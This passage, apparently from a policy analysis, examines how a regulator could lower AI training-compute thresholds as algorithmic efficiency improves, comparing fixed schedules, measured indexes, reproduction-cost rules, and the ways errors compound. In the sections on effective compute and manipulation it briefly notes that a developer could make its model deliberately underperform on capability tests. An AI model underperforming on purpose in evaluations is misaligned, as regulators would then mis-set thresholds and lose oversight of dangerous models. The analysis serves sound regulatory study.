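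A leading developer's pretraining can barely improve for years and then improve very quickly. A schedule with a constant rate would have lowered the threshold too fast for OpenAI's pretraining before 2026 and may lower it too slowly now.

### Whose methods count

A(t), the efficiency of training methods, can refer to the best method anyone knows, the leading developers' methods, or publicly available methods. Nobody can observe the first, since it may be in a single researcher's notes. In practice the choice is between the other two.

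The two probably differ a good deal. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Pachocki likewise considers it a drawback that competitors can tell from the loss record where OpenAI stands. For public methods, the two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. They tested their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so we can infer little about advanced abilities from this.

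Differences between developers can also bias the scaling-law estimate, making it too low if the developers with the best methods do the largest training runs, and too high if those developers have less compute than others.

Suppose leading companies need a quarter as much compute as developers using public methods. If the threshold is based on public methods, a leading company could build a dangerous model with a quarter of the threshold amount. If it is based on the leading companies' methods, a university that reached the threshold would have to comply even though its model would be much weaker. For a reporting duty, missing the company's model is the worse mistake, because it leaves the government unaware of the models it most needs to know about. A test of revenue or research spending, like the one Anthropic proposes, would exempt the university.

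This choice affects where the threshold starts more than how fast it falls. If public methods trail the leaders' by a steady twelve months, both improve at the same yearly rate. A regulator with only public data could measure that rate and set the threshold lower to account for the estimated gap. But if companies publish less, the gap grows, and a schedule based on the public rate would lower the threshold too slowly.

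### Choosing an anchor

A regulator could judge an estimate by five criteria:

- relevance: whether it measures the compute needed for a dangerous ability, including later stages of training;
- range: whether it covers training runs near the threshold, now and after several cuts;
- data: whether outsiders can check the inputs;
- stability: whether reasonable changes of method leave the answer much the same;
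- speed: how soon a change of pace shows up.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Relevance | Range | Data | Stability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (scaling law) | 2.7× | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Gundlach and colleagues (experiments) | 2.1× | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Patel and Han (public recipes and data) | 1.9× | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
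| Whitfill and colleagues (task length) | 3.5× | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (combined benchmarks) | 6× | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Scher (catch-up, median) | 16× | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | 10× | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Pachocki (OpenAI's loss record) | None | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |

The estimates with the best data and the steadiest results are the least relevant to danger. Researchers can run clean experiments that use small models or measure loss, but the abilities that worry legislators appear in large models after several stages of training, and companies publish little about those stages.

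A slow anchor of 2× to 3× a year has the best-documented evidence. If it had applied to the 10^26 FLOP threshold since October 2023, the threshold would now be between about 3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. It also costs small developers less, and a legislature can always make an additional cut. But these rates largely leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025. A slow anchor therefore suits a law like the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

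A middle anchor of 6× to 10× a year includes more of those gains. At 6×, the 2023 threshold would now be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. But the 6× figure depends heavily on a few Llama models, and the 10× figure is Ho's own judgement.

The argument for a fast anchor of 16× to 20× a year is that it comes closest to measuring how little compute somebody now needs to reproduce a given model, which is what the regulator wants to know. If a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, as supporters of a ban believe, a threshold that is too low is the safer error. But at 16× a year, the 2023 threshold would now be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, only twice the level below which MIRI's draft treaty would leave training unmonitored. A threshold that low would cover many harmless models. The rate also comes from general benchmarks, on which copies trained with little compute tend to look best.

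For a reporting threshold tied to a fixed ability, the middle anchor seems the best starting assumption, and its lower end seems safer than its upper end. The slow rates leave out too much of how developers now improve their models, and the fast ones probably count some gains from imitation that would not carry over to dangerous abilities. The evidence for 6× is still thin, so a regulator who adopts it should choose a few existing models with worrying abilities and keep checking how much compute others need to match them.

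## What rule could turn an estimate of progress into a threshold?

A regulator who has chosen an estimate of algorithmic progress still needs a formula that converts it into a legal threshold on a given date. The main candidates are a fixed schedule, a re-estimated index and reproduction cost. In these formulas, T(n) is the threshold after n years:

- A fixed schedule cuts the threshold by the same factor k every year, whatever happens to training methods: T(n) = T(0) / k^n. Yearly halving means k = 2.
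- A re-estimated index cuts it by g(n), the progress that an appointed body measures for year n: T(n) = T(n − 1) / g(n).
- Reproduction cost sets it at the least training compute with which anyone has demonstrably matched a named reference model: T(n) = the smallest C among all accepted demonstrations up to year n.

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that officials revise from a "dynamic value" that changes according to a rule. All three formulas, including the fixed schedule, are dynamic in this sense. Heim and Koessler would still let officials correct a dynamic threshold, and think somebody should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing.

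### One example under each rule

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. Training efficiency improves 3× in the first year, 10× in the second and 2× in the third, for cumulative gains of 3×, 30× and 60×. But public demonstrations lag behind these gains, and the best public reproduction of a 10^26 FLOP reference model uses 1/2 of the original compute by the end of the first year, 1/8 by the end of the second and 1/40 by the end of the third.

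| End of year | Yearly halving (FLOP) | Index without delay (FLOP) | Index one year late (FLOP) | Reproduction cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The index without delay gives the correct threshold in every row because the example assumes perfect measurement. Yearly halving sets the threshold 1.5× too high after one year and 7.5× too high after both two and three years. The reproduction-cost threshold is never more than 3.75× too high, but only because people in the example keep publishing reproductions that use less compute. If nobody had improved on the first year's 2× reduction by the end of the second year, that threshold would have stayed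 at 5 × 10^25, which is 15× too high and worse than any other column.

No agency could run the index without delay, because developers have to release the year's models, evaluators have to test them, and the agency has to publish a new number. With a delay of one year, the formula becomes T(n) = T(n − 1) / g(n − 1), and the threshold is always too high by the latest year's progress (3×, then 10×, then 2×).

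The agency could fill the gap with a forecast, for instance by assuming that each year's progress will match the previous year's. At the end of the second year, it would know about the first year's 3×, assume another 3×, and set the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25, which is 3.3× too high. A year later, it would know about the 10× leap, assume another, and set the threshold at 3.3 × 10^23, which is 5× too low. The law would then cover harmless models because the agency had forecast a second breakthrough that didn't happen.

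### Matching a reference model

A rule based on reproduction cost wouldn't require an estimate of the rate of progress, but the law would have to specify the reference model, how to test for equivalence and how to prove the compute used. A small working version exists in nanochat, a public project for training small language models cheaply, run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Under the rules in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, contestants compete to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The model must exceed GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests.

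Researchers devised CORE years after OpenAI released GPT-2, but they could still score GPT-2 on it because the model's weights are public. A regulator who named a proprietary model would need its developer to keep a working copy, because companies retire models and old tests eventually need replacing. The rule also requires a model that already exists, so it could not have started with the American threshold in 2023.

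The test of equivalence is harder to get right. Karpathy ran the same nanochat recipe seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the runs scored below GPT-2. The average beat GPT-2 by only 0.0006, while single runs typically varied by about 0.005, so seven runs were not enough to show that the recipe was better. If a law accepted the lowest-compute run that ever passed, somebody could repeat a slightly inadequate recipe until one run passed by chance. nanochat deals with this by averaging repeated runs and also checking prediction error. Nobody will repeat a 10^25 FLOP run seven times, so a legal test would need a safety margin instead.

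A model may also beat GPT-2 on CORE, which averages 22 tests, while doing worse on several of them. A legal test should therefore compare dangerous abilities directly, using questions that developers have not seen. It should also cap how much text each model may produce before answering, since the computing used for long answers can offset a reduction in training compute, as with Alibaba's newer model in Scher's comparison.

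A nanochat entry documents its compute with the exact code, the command that started the run and the program's log. The log for the first record, in January 2026, shows 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, and anyone can check this by repeating the run for about $73. A regulator could not repeat a run near 10^25 FLOP and would depend on training logs and cloud records. Hours of chip time give only an upper limit on the compute used. At their rated speed, the eight H100s in the January run could have performed about 1.7 × 10^20 operations in its three hours, four times what the log shows.

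The proof has to be in FLOP, because the dollar figures also reflect better chips and software and so exaggerate algorithmic progress. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy compares the $73 with about $43,000 in 2019, which is a roughly 600-fold reduction in cost, or 2.5× a year. Gundlach uses an estimate that GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) in training, which for a model with 1.5 billion parameters means about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The January run therefore reduced FLOP by a factor of about 21, or 1.5× a year. Gundlach thinks the token count could be off by a factor of three either way, which would put the annual rate between 1.3× and 1.8×.

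Setting the threshold at the compute needed to reproduce GPT-2 has an advantage over using an index, because the threshold would be 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP regardless of how much compute OpenAI used in 2019. An index needs the ratio between old and new compute, so any uncertainty about the 2019 figure carries over into the index.

Contestants may also change the training data. In March 2026, switching to a dataset from Nvidia cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02, the largest single gain among the first few records. A legal rule should count such gains, since whoever has the better data needs less compute. But it would have to exclude data that contains the test questions and specify whether a reproduction may learn from the reference model's outputs.

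*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* puts the FLOP needed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 1/170 of what the original run used. Under reproduction cost, that estimate would not lower the threshold until somebody demonstrated it by training such a model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the attempt would cost a little over $1,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. At the same prices, the example's second-year reproduction, which uses 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $9 million, excluding any failed attempts. Failed attempts should not count toward the threshold if the successful recipe is public, because the next developer can skip them.

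### Does success at GPT-2's scale carry over?

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Gundlach analysed, is an older contest related to nanochat's and uses a model with about 124 million active parameters. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. By June, Wang (2026) had reported an AI-assisted record of 77.34 seconds. Gundlach finds that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations, with other improvements contributing only about 1.1×.

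The yearly rate depends on the start date. Gundlach treats the 45-minute starting point as roughly equivalent to 2019 methods and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives 1.6× a year. Over the 22 months of the contest, the same gain comes to between 6× and 7× a year. The contest rate is higher largely because contestants spent much of the first year catching up with methods already published. METR sorted the records and attributed a 6.7× speedup to ideas taken directly from papers or existing software, 3.0× to adaptations of existing ideas, and 1.6× to ideas invented in the contest.

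The compute needed to reproduce a given capability would behave in the same way. It falls when somebody combines known methods and demonstrates the result, which may be years after the methods appeared. A regulator who saw the threshold drop 15× in a few months might only be seeing the combined effect of methods that had accumulated earlier.

There is some evidence that gains at this scale carry over to larger models. Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* reproduces the contest's notes on scaling up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The scaled-up model matched the large version of GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5× reduction in cost. At the original size, the recipe was between 3.4× and 3.8× faster than the starting point, so most, but not all, of the gain survived a twelvefold increase in size. Muon, a training method from the contest, was later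 used to train much bigger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

One of the lessons in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* is that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer", although Karpathy also found that many ideas did. In March 2026, changes that an AI system had found on a 12-layer model cut the record time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. nanochat accepts only changes that work across a range of model sizes, and a regulator could copy that rule.

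Small contests can also miss gains that depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose most important innovations work best in large models. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips.

The American threshold is about 2.3 million times the compute of nanochat's January run, and nobody has tested the GPT-2 contests' recipes across that range. The errors also go in both directions, so the contests are poor evidence for the number itself, though they are good evidence that outsiders can run a reproduction rule with a public test and full records. Reproductions near the threshold would mostly have to come from companies that happened to match an older model while building a product, as Alibaba did with an eleventh of the compute.

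### Leaving the number alone and counting effective compute

A legislature could instead keep 10^26 in the statute and apply it to effective compute. If an agency publishes one efficiency factor for everybody, this rule is equivalent to the re-estimated index.

The law could settle whose methods count by using a separate factor for each developer's own methods, which would change which models it covers. Suppose a leading company and a university each train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the second year. The company's methods are 40 times as efficient as those in use on the starting date, and the university's are five times as efficient. Their effective compute is 2 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law would cover only the company. A common threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover both, although the university's model is far weaker.

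Heim and Koessler's objections apply mainly to this individual version. Somebody has to choose a performance measure and decide at what stage of training, and with what prompts, to apply it. If the measure is a score on practical tests, a developer can deliberately make its model underperform. Outsiders may need proprietary information to verify the result. If a company published both its training compute and its effective compute, rivals could divide one by the other and learn how efficient its methods were. Heim and Koessler also worry that regulators would see a measure combining compute and ability as complete enough to neglect further testing.

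The most serious practical problem is timing, because a developer can only forecast a model's performance before the run. It might expect the model to fall below the threshold, then learn from the test after training that it should have given notice months earlier. Heim and Koessler think effective compute currently suits companies' internal use, such as deciding when to pause training for safety checks. They consider it promising and hope a standard set of tests could eventually make it as useful as GDP per capita.

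### Notice, and models already trained

Developers plan large runs months ahead, and a fixed schedule is the easiest rule to plan around. If the threshold halves every year, a company considering a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP knows from the start that the law will cover the run only once the threshold drops from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25, and it knows which year that will happen. If the threshold followed an index of measured progress, the company would have to guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 2× to 200× in a year, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 to anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^23 the next year.

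Under an index, an agency can give notice by publishing each number before it takes effect, but this adds to the delay. If methods improve by a steady factor g each year, a threshold that takes effect d years after the measurement is too high by a factor of g^d. Six months' notice makes it 1.7× too high if progress is 3× a year, and 3.2× too high if it is 10×. A rule based on reproduction cost needs a notice period even more, because a single publication could otherwise change the law as soon as it appeared. In the speedrun, for example, two records have the same date in October 2024. An agency could collect new demonstrations and adopt the best one on a fixed day each year.

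The law must also say which threshold applies to existing models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the starting date, when the threshold is 10^26. If the threshold halves every year, after two years it will be 2.5 × 10^25, and the model will be above it without having become more capable. Its effective compute will still be 4 × 10^25 because it was trained with the old methods. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed ability, each model should be subject to the threshold in force when it was trained. Using the date when training began would give developers certainty, but would encourage them to start runs just before a cut and keep them going. A deadline for finishing would limit this, as would small monthly cuts of about 5.6%, which halve the threshold in a year.

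The exemption for an old model should end if its developer trains it much further with newer methods. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Even a fivefold gain would make the 4 × 10^25 FLOP model equivalent to one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this with a separate limit on post-training.

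Exempting old models creates resentment when the threshold is a ban. Nardo's proposed limit would have kept anyone from training a new model of GPT-4's size until about 2029, and one reader objected that everyone except OpenAI would be "2nd-class entities" until then. A ban whose threshold falls faster than methods improve has the same problem, because newcomers are forbidden to build what established companies lawfully own. If the threshold falls exactly as fast as methods improve, newcomers can always build a model as capable as the best one the law allowed at the start.

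### Stalls, leaps and manipulation

If progress stopped after the first year of the example, the correct threshold would stay at 3.3 × 10^25, but yearly halving would lower it to 1.25 × 10^25 by the end of the third year. An accurate index would stop falling, and so would reproduction cost once people had caught up with known methods. However, a pause in demonstrations is hard to interpret. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth. A regulator in June could not have told whether methods had reached a limit or contestants had lost interest.

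Sudden leaps in algorithmic progress are more dangerous, and a fixed schedule can't adjust to them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over all the research inside an AI company. If better algorithms supplied all of that gain, the correct threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^20 FLOP, but a schedule that halves the threshold yearly would lower it only to 5 × 10^25. An index with a year's delay would not reflect any of this gain until the year was over.

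A law could combine two rules by setting the threshold at the scheduled level or the compute needed for reproduction, whichever is lower. In the example, this gives the same numbers as the reproduction rule alone. But if nobody published a better reproduction in the second year, the threshold would still fall to 2.5 × 10^25 instead of staying at 5 × 10^25. Developers would know the highest the threshold could be in any future year, though not how much lower it might go. The threshold would still fall too far if algorithmic progress stalled, so officials would need the power to suspend the schedule.

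Under a fixed schedule, the only things anyone can manipulate are the timing of runs and, through lobbying, the rate itself. Under an index, companies could withhold data or hold back their models in tests, so it matters who does the measuring. A rule based on reproduction cost is more vulnerable to manipulation because a single result determines the threshold. A campaigner or a rival could tune a cheap model to the equivalence test and lower the threshold for everyone. Open code would help, but errors can go unnoticed there too. METR describes a setting in the speedrun's code that had no effect, a problem that went unnoticed for months until an AI agent found it.

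The opposite problem is probably worse. Speedrun contestants publish their records because they want credit, but a company that could match the reference model with a tenth of the compute would gain nothing by proving it, since the proof would help competitors and bring more of its models under the law. The regulator might have to organise reproductions itself, perhaps with AI agents doing much of the work. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tried agents on a version of the speedrun, found them very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but poor at coming up with new ideas. Such agents could bring the compute needed to match the reference model closer to what published methods allow, but would probably not find a method that a company had kept secret.

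## How do errors compound over successive cuts?

Under a fixed schedule or a yearly index, each cut starts from the threshold the previous cut set, so an error in the first year still affects the threshold in the tenth. Its effect by then depends on whether later errors offset it or add to it.

### Adding up yearly errors

The arithmetic is easiest in logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number, log10, counts the factors of ten in it: log10 of 10^26 is 26, and log10 of 2 is about 0.3. Dividing one number by another means subtracting their logarithms. If g1, g2 and so on are the true yearly gains in efficiency, the correct threshold after n years is

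log10 T(n) = log10 T(0) − (log10 g1 + log10 g2 + … + log10 gn)

An agency has only estimates of these gains. Call e1 the amount by which its first estimate is too high in log10, e2 the same for the second, and so on. Its threshold then misses the correct one by

−(e1 + e2 + … + en)

Yearly errors in measuring progress add up in the logarithm of the threshold, so they multiply in the threshold itself, which is set in FLOP. An agency that overestimates progress sets the threshold too low.

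Suppose each year's estimate is off by 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6, such as measuring 4.8× when the truth is 3×. If the error is shared, meaning it has the same size and direction every year, the total after n years is 0.2 × n. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their squares add, which makes the typical total 0.2 × √n.

Real errors usually fall somewhere in between. With a yearly error of typical size s and a correlation ρ between any two years, the typical total is

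s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

which gives s√n when ρ is 0 and sn when ρ is 1.

| Years | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Fully shared (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 3 | 2.2× | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| 5 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 10 | 4.3× | 30× | 100× |

A small error shared by every cut eventually outweighs a larger one that is independent from year to year. If the yearly noise is 0.3 and the shared bias is 0.15, the noise contributes more to the total error for the first four years, and the bias contributes more after that.

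### Five years from 10^26 FLOP

The scaling-law fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues puts the halving time at about 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14. For a single cut, the choice within that interval hardly matters. After five years it matters a great deal:

| Halving time | Yearly cut | Threshold after one year (FLOP) | Threshold after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
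| 8 months | 2.8× | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

The highest threshold is 2.9 times the lowest after one year and about 200 times the lowest after five. This calculation applies the same error to every cut, which is appropriate because the interval describes uncertainty about a single average rate.

Pooling the same study's ten best equations widens the interval for the halving time to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. At 17.6 months, the threshold after five years is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 1.5 months, it is about 9 × 10^13 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in a third of a second. The task-length estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, 1.9× to 37× a year, gives a threshold between 3.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Both ranges are too wide to write into law for five years without new measurements along the way.

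A fixed schedule has the same problem if its rate is wrong. If the schedule cuts the threshold by a factor of k each year and algorithms really improve by a factor of g, the threshold is too high by a factor of (g/k)^n after n years. Yearly halving lowers a threshold of 10^26 to about 3.1 × 10^24 in five years. If progress was really 3× a year, that is 7.6× too high, or about 22 months behind. If it was 10× a year, the threshold is about 3,000× too high. If a legislature instead wrote 10× a year into the statute and progress was really 3×, the threshold would be about 400× too low after five years.

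### Why the same error tends to recur

Partly to keep its numbers comparable, an agency would probably use the same method, the same kinds of data and many of the same benchmarks every year, so any flaw in them would recur.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes one such flaw in the scaling-law fit. The fit estimates progress by dividing the yearly fall in loss by β, which measures how much loss falls when developers use more data. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods tend to use less data, the extra data that others use looks less valuable than it is. The fit then underestimates β and therefore overestimates progress.

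β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit. On a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the fit may overstate progress about ninefold. If so, the true halving time would be six years rather than eight months, and after five years of cuts the threshold would be about 100× too low. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

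Whitfill also simulated the bias with the real dataset sizes and dates, a true growth rate of 45% a year and invented differences between developers. The estimated growth rate was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. If an agency treated these as continuous growth rates and cut a threshold accordingly for five years, the threshold would end up about 4× too high with the first estimate and 11× too low with the second. The sizes of these errors depend on Whitfill's assumptions, but collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the bias. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

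Omitting a source of progress from the index has the same effect. Patel and Han measured a 12× gain from better data over six years, an average of 0.18 a year in log10, which is close to the 0.2 in the worked example. An index that tracked only training recipes would miss that gain, and after five years the threshold would be about 8× too high.

But some shared errors don't compound. If an agency overestimates the compute behind every model by a factor of two, the error cancels when it divides last year's figure by this year's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found something similar in METR's time-horizon data. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time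 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Mowshowitz likewise suggests in Don't Worry About the Vase that loss figures are useful even if nobody can yet compare them between companies, because the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

This protection fails if the error changes as models improve. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time. Small errors in a trend can also grow when an agency converts the trend into compute. With the rounded inputs used earlier for Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a doubling time 10% shorter gives algorithmic progress of 4.6× a year, and one 10% longer gives 2.7×. Thresholds lowered at those two rates would be 14× apart after five years.

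Independent errors also matter, because measurements over short periods are very noisy. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family at the same compute. Over one seven-month interval, the gain was equivalent to almost four times the compute, while two related three-month intervals showed little gain. The yearly rates range from about 1× to 10×, with higher rates over longer intervals. With so few comparisons, that pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, an agency that multiplied short-interval results together would underestimate progress.

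### Chain drift

Statisticians who measure inflation have long faced a related problem. They can compare today's prices directly with those of a base year, or multiply together the changes from each period to the next. Economists call the second kind of index chained, and they call any gap between the two results chain drift.

*Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an example in which one good costs $1, another costs $2, and they swap prices every period. One price doubles while the other halves, and the average of the two price ratios, 2 and 1/2, is 1.25. The index therefore shows 25% inflation every period, although prices have no upward trend.

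An efficiency index could do the same. Suppose an agency tracks the compute needed to pass a mathematics test and a coding test. In the first year, measured efficiency doubles on mathematics and halves on coding, perhaps because a different mix of companies published their results. These changes reverse the next year and keep alternating. The agency averages the two ratios and records progress of 1.25× each year. After four years it has cut the threshold by a factor of 2.4, and after ten by a factor of 9.3, although nobody has become more efficient. A geometric mean avoids this particular error, since the square root of 2 × 1/2 is 1.

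Chaining is harmless if the agency measures the same thing in the same way throughout. If C0, C1 and C2 are the compute needed to pass one unchanging test in successive years, then

(C0/C1) × (C1/C2) = C0/C2

and any mistake about C1 disappears. But AI benchmarks wear out within a few years, so the agency has to replace them. If it measures the middle year once with the old test and again with the new one, the two values of C1 no longer cancel, and every change of test adds a new error.

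Drift in price indexes can be tiny or very large. The Bureau's study, which covered December 1999 to December 2017, estimated that drift added only 0.11% to price change in its main chained index. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* examined checkout records for 19 kinds of supermarket goods. Estimates from a well-designed chained index differed by between 0.28% and 29.73%, depending on how the researchers grouped the data over time. With a cruder formula, the largest difference was over 46,000%. Diewert (2021), in *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices*, warns that when prices and quantities fluctuate strongly, chained indexes typically show trends "too large to be credible".

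An AI index would probably behave more like the supermarket data than the national index, because it would rely on few models and progress is uneven. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the improvements partly overlapped, so a regulator who multiplied their separate gains would set the threshold 2.7× too low.

An agency could also borrow the unity test from price statisticians, who repeat the first period's data at the end of a series and check that the chained index returns to 1. The agency would enter its starting-year models as if they were next year's releases and run the same check. The test would catch drift but not every shared bias. For example, a method that doubled every gain in log10 would also double the final fall, so its index would still return to 1.

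### Measuring again from the starting date

Rebasing means measuring total progress since the starting date again, instead of adding another yearly estimate to a chain. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, a chained threshold is typically off by 4.3× after ten years, while a rebased one is off by 1.6×. Progress is harder to measure across ten years than across one, so the rebased error may exceed 1.6×, but rebasing is still better as long as its error stays below 4.3×.

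Comparisons over longer periods also make some kinds of imprecision less important. When Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models with the same training budget, they accepted any model within a factor of √2 of that budget, so the budgets of two models treated as equal could differ twofold. If progress is 3× a year, a twofold error equals nearly two-thirds of one year's progress but only about an eighth of five years' progress.

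Rebasing lets an agency correct past errors once it has a better way to measure progress. If five years of overestimates have made the threshold 10× too low, an agency that rebases can remove the error in one step, while one that chains its estimates can improve only its future cuts and is left with the tenfold error. Rebasing with the same biased method does not remove the bias, since a method that exaggerates each year's progress will usually exaggerate the total too.

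The main drawback of measuring from a fixed starting point is that it gets harder as models outgrow the old tests. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues projected what it would take to match two older models, they stopped once the model or its dataset was 1,000 times larger or smaller than the original, because they thought projections beyond that would be unreliable. At 3× a year, total efficiency gains pass 1,000× in a little over six years. An agency might therefore chain estimates together for a year or two at a time, remeasure from the starting point every two or three years, and eventually have to choose a newer reference model. Companies would also have to adjust to a threshold that sometimes moved a long way at once.

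### Caps and smoothing

A cap limits how far the threshold can move in one year, mainly to contain a single bad measurement. Suppose true progress is 3× but the agency measures 100×. The threshold would be 33× too low without a cap, but a 5× cap would reduce that error to 1.7× and give the agency a year to find its mistake.

The cost comes when a leap is real. Suppose progress runs at 3× a year, jumps to 100× for one year and then returns to 3×. If the law carries the unused part of the cut forward, the threshold can catch up only by the difference between the cap and ordinary progress:

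| Largest yearly cut | Threshold too high after the jump | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 25× | 11 |
| 5× | 20× | 6 |
| 10× | 10× | 2 |

If the law does not carry forward the part of a cut that exceeds the cap, the threshold never catches up with algorithmic progress. A cap close to the normal rate of progress is therefore dangerous, even though it looks prudent. A cap loose enough to be safe after a real jump in progress gives little protection against a jump that is only a measurement error.

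Smoothing spreads each measurement over several years, for example by cutting the threshold by the geometric mean of the last three years' progress. This makes thresholds easier to plan around but does little about compounding, because each year's error still enters the threshold in full over three cuts. Smoothing also delays the response to real jumps in progress. If methods don't improve for two years and then improve 27× in the third, the threshold is 9× too high that year, 3× too high the next and correct the year after, assuming no further progress.

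The 2026 break that Cotra and Denain identified in OpenAI's loss record shows how hard it is to choose between these rules when a break appears. OpenAI had measured the loss on a single fixed sample of its own code, so an agency could reasonably have suspected an error and wanted a cap. If gw is right that two years of research took effect at once, the jump was real, but progress was unlikely to continue at that pace. A three-year average would then have left the threshold too high when the more capable models appeared, but would eventually have given about the right long-run rate.

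### Raising the threshold after a mistake

If an agency may lower the threshold but never raise it, random measurement errors will push the threshold too low over time. Suppose algorithmic progress stops, and yearly errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log10. The agency will measure a small gain about half the time and cut the threshold, but it can't raise the threshold when it measures a small loss. The threshold therefore falls by an average of 0.08 a year in log10. That makes it 2.5× too low after five years and 6.3× too low after ten, even though the measurements are right on average.

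So there is a good case for corrections in both directions. But every upward correction gives companies something to lobby for, and some effects of a wrong threshold can't be undone. Companies can restart harmless projects they delayed or abandoned because the threshold was too low. If it was too high, however, somebody may have built a dangerous model and released its weights, and lowering the threshold later won't recall them.

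This also limits how far a regulator can copy the way statisticians handle revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its chained price index in preliminary form, issues three interim versions and settles the final number after a year. An agency could publish provisional thresholds too, but it would be unfair to punish a developer for a training run that was lawful under the threshold in force at the time.

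An expiry date limits how long errors can accumulate before a review. If every annual cut shares an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, a schedule that lapses after three years is at most 4× off. If the threshold then returns to its original level after three years of 3× cuts, it jumps 27-fold overnight. If it freezes instead, it starts going out of date. The safest version keeps the old schedule running until an agency has rebased it, so that nobody can use delay or deadlock to weaken the law.

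### When one mistake costs more than the other

A threshold that is too high misses dangerous models, and one that is too low burdens developers of harmless ones. The best threshold is at the central estimate only if these mistakes are equally serious.

Suppose a threshold that is ten times too high does an amount of harm a, one that is ten times too low does an amount b, and harm grows in proportion to the error in log10. A slightly lower threshold helps if the correct one is lower still, and hurts otherwise. These effects balance when

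a × (chance that the correct threshold is lower) = b × (chance that it is higher)

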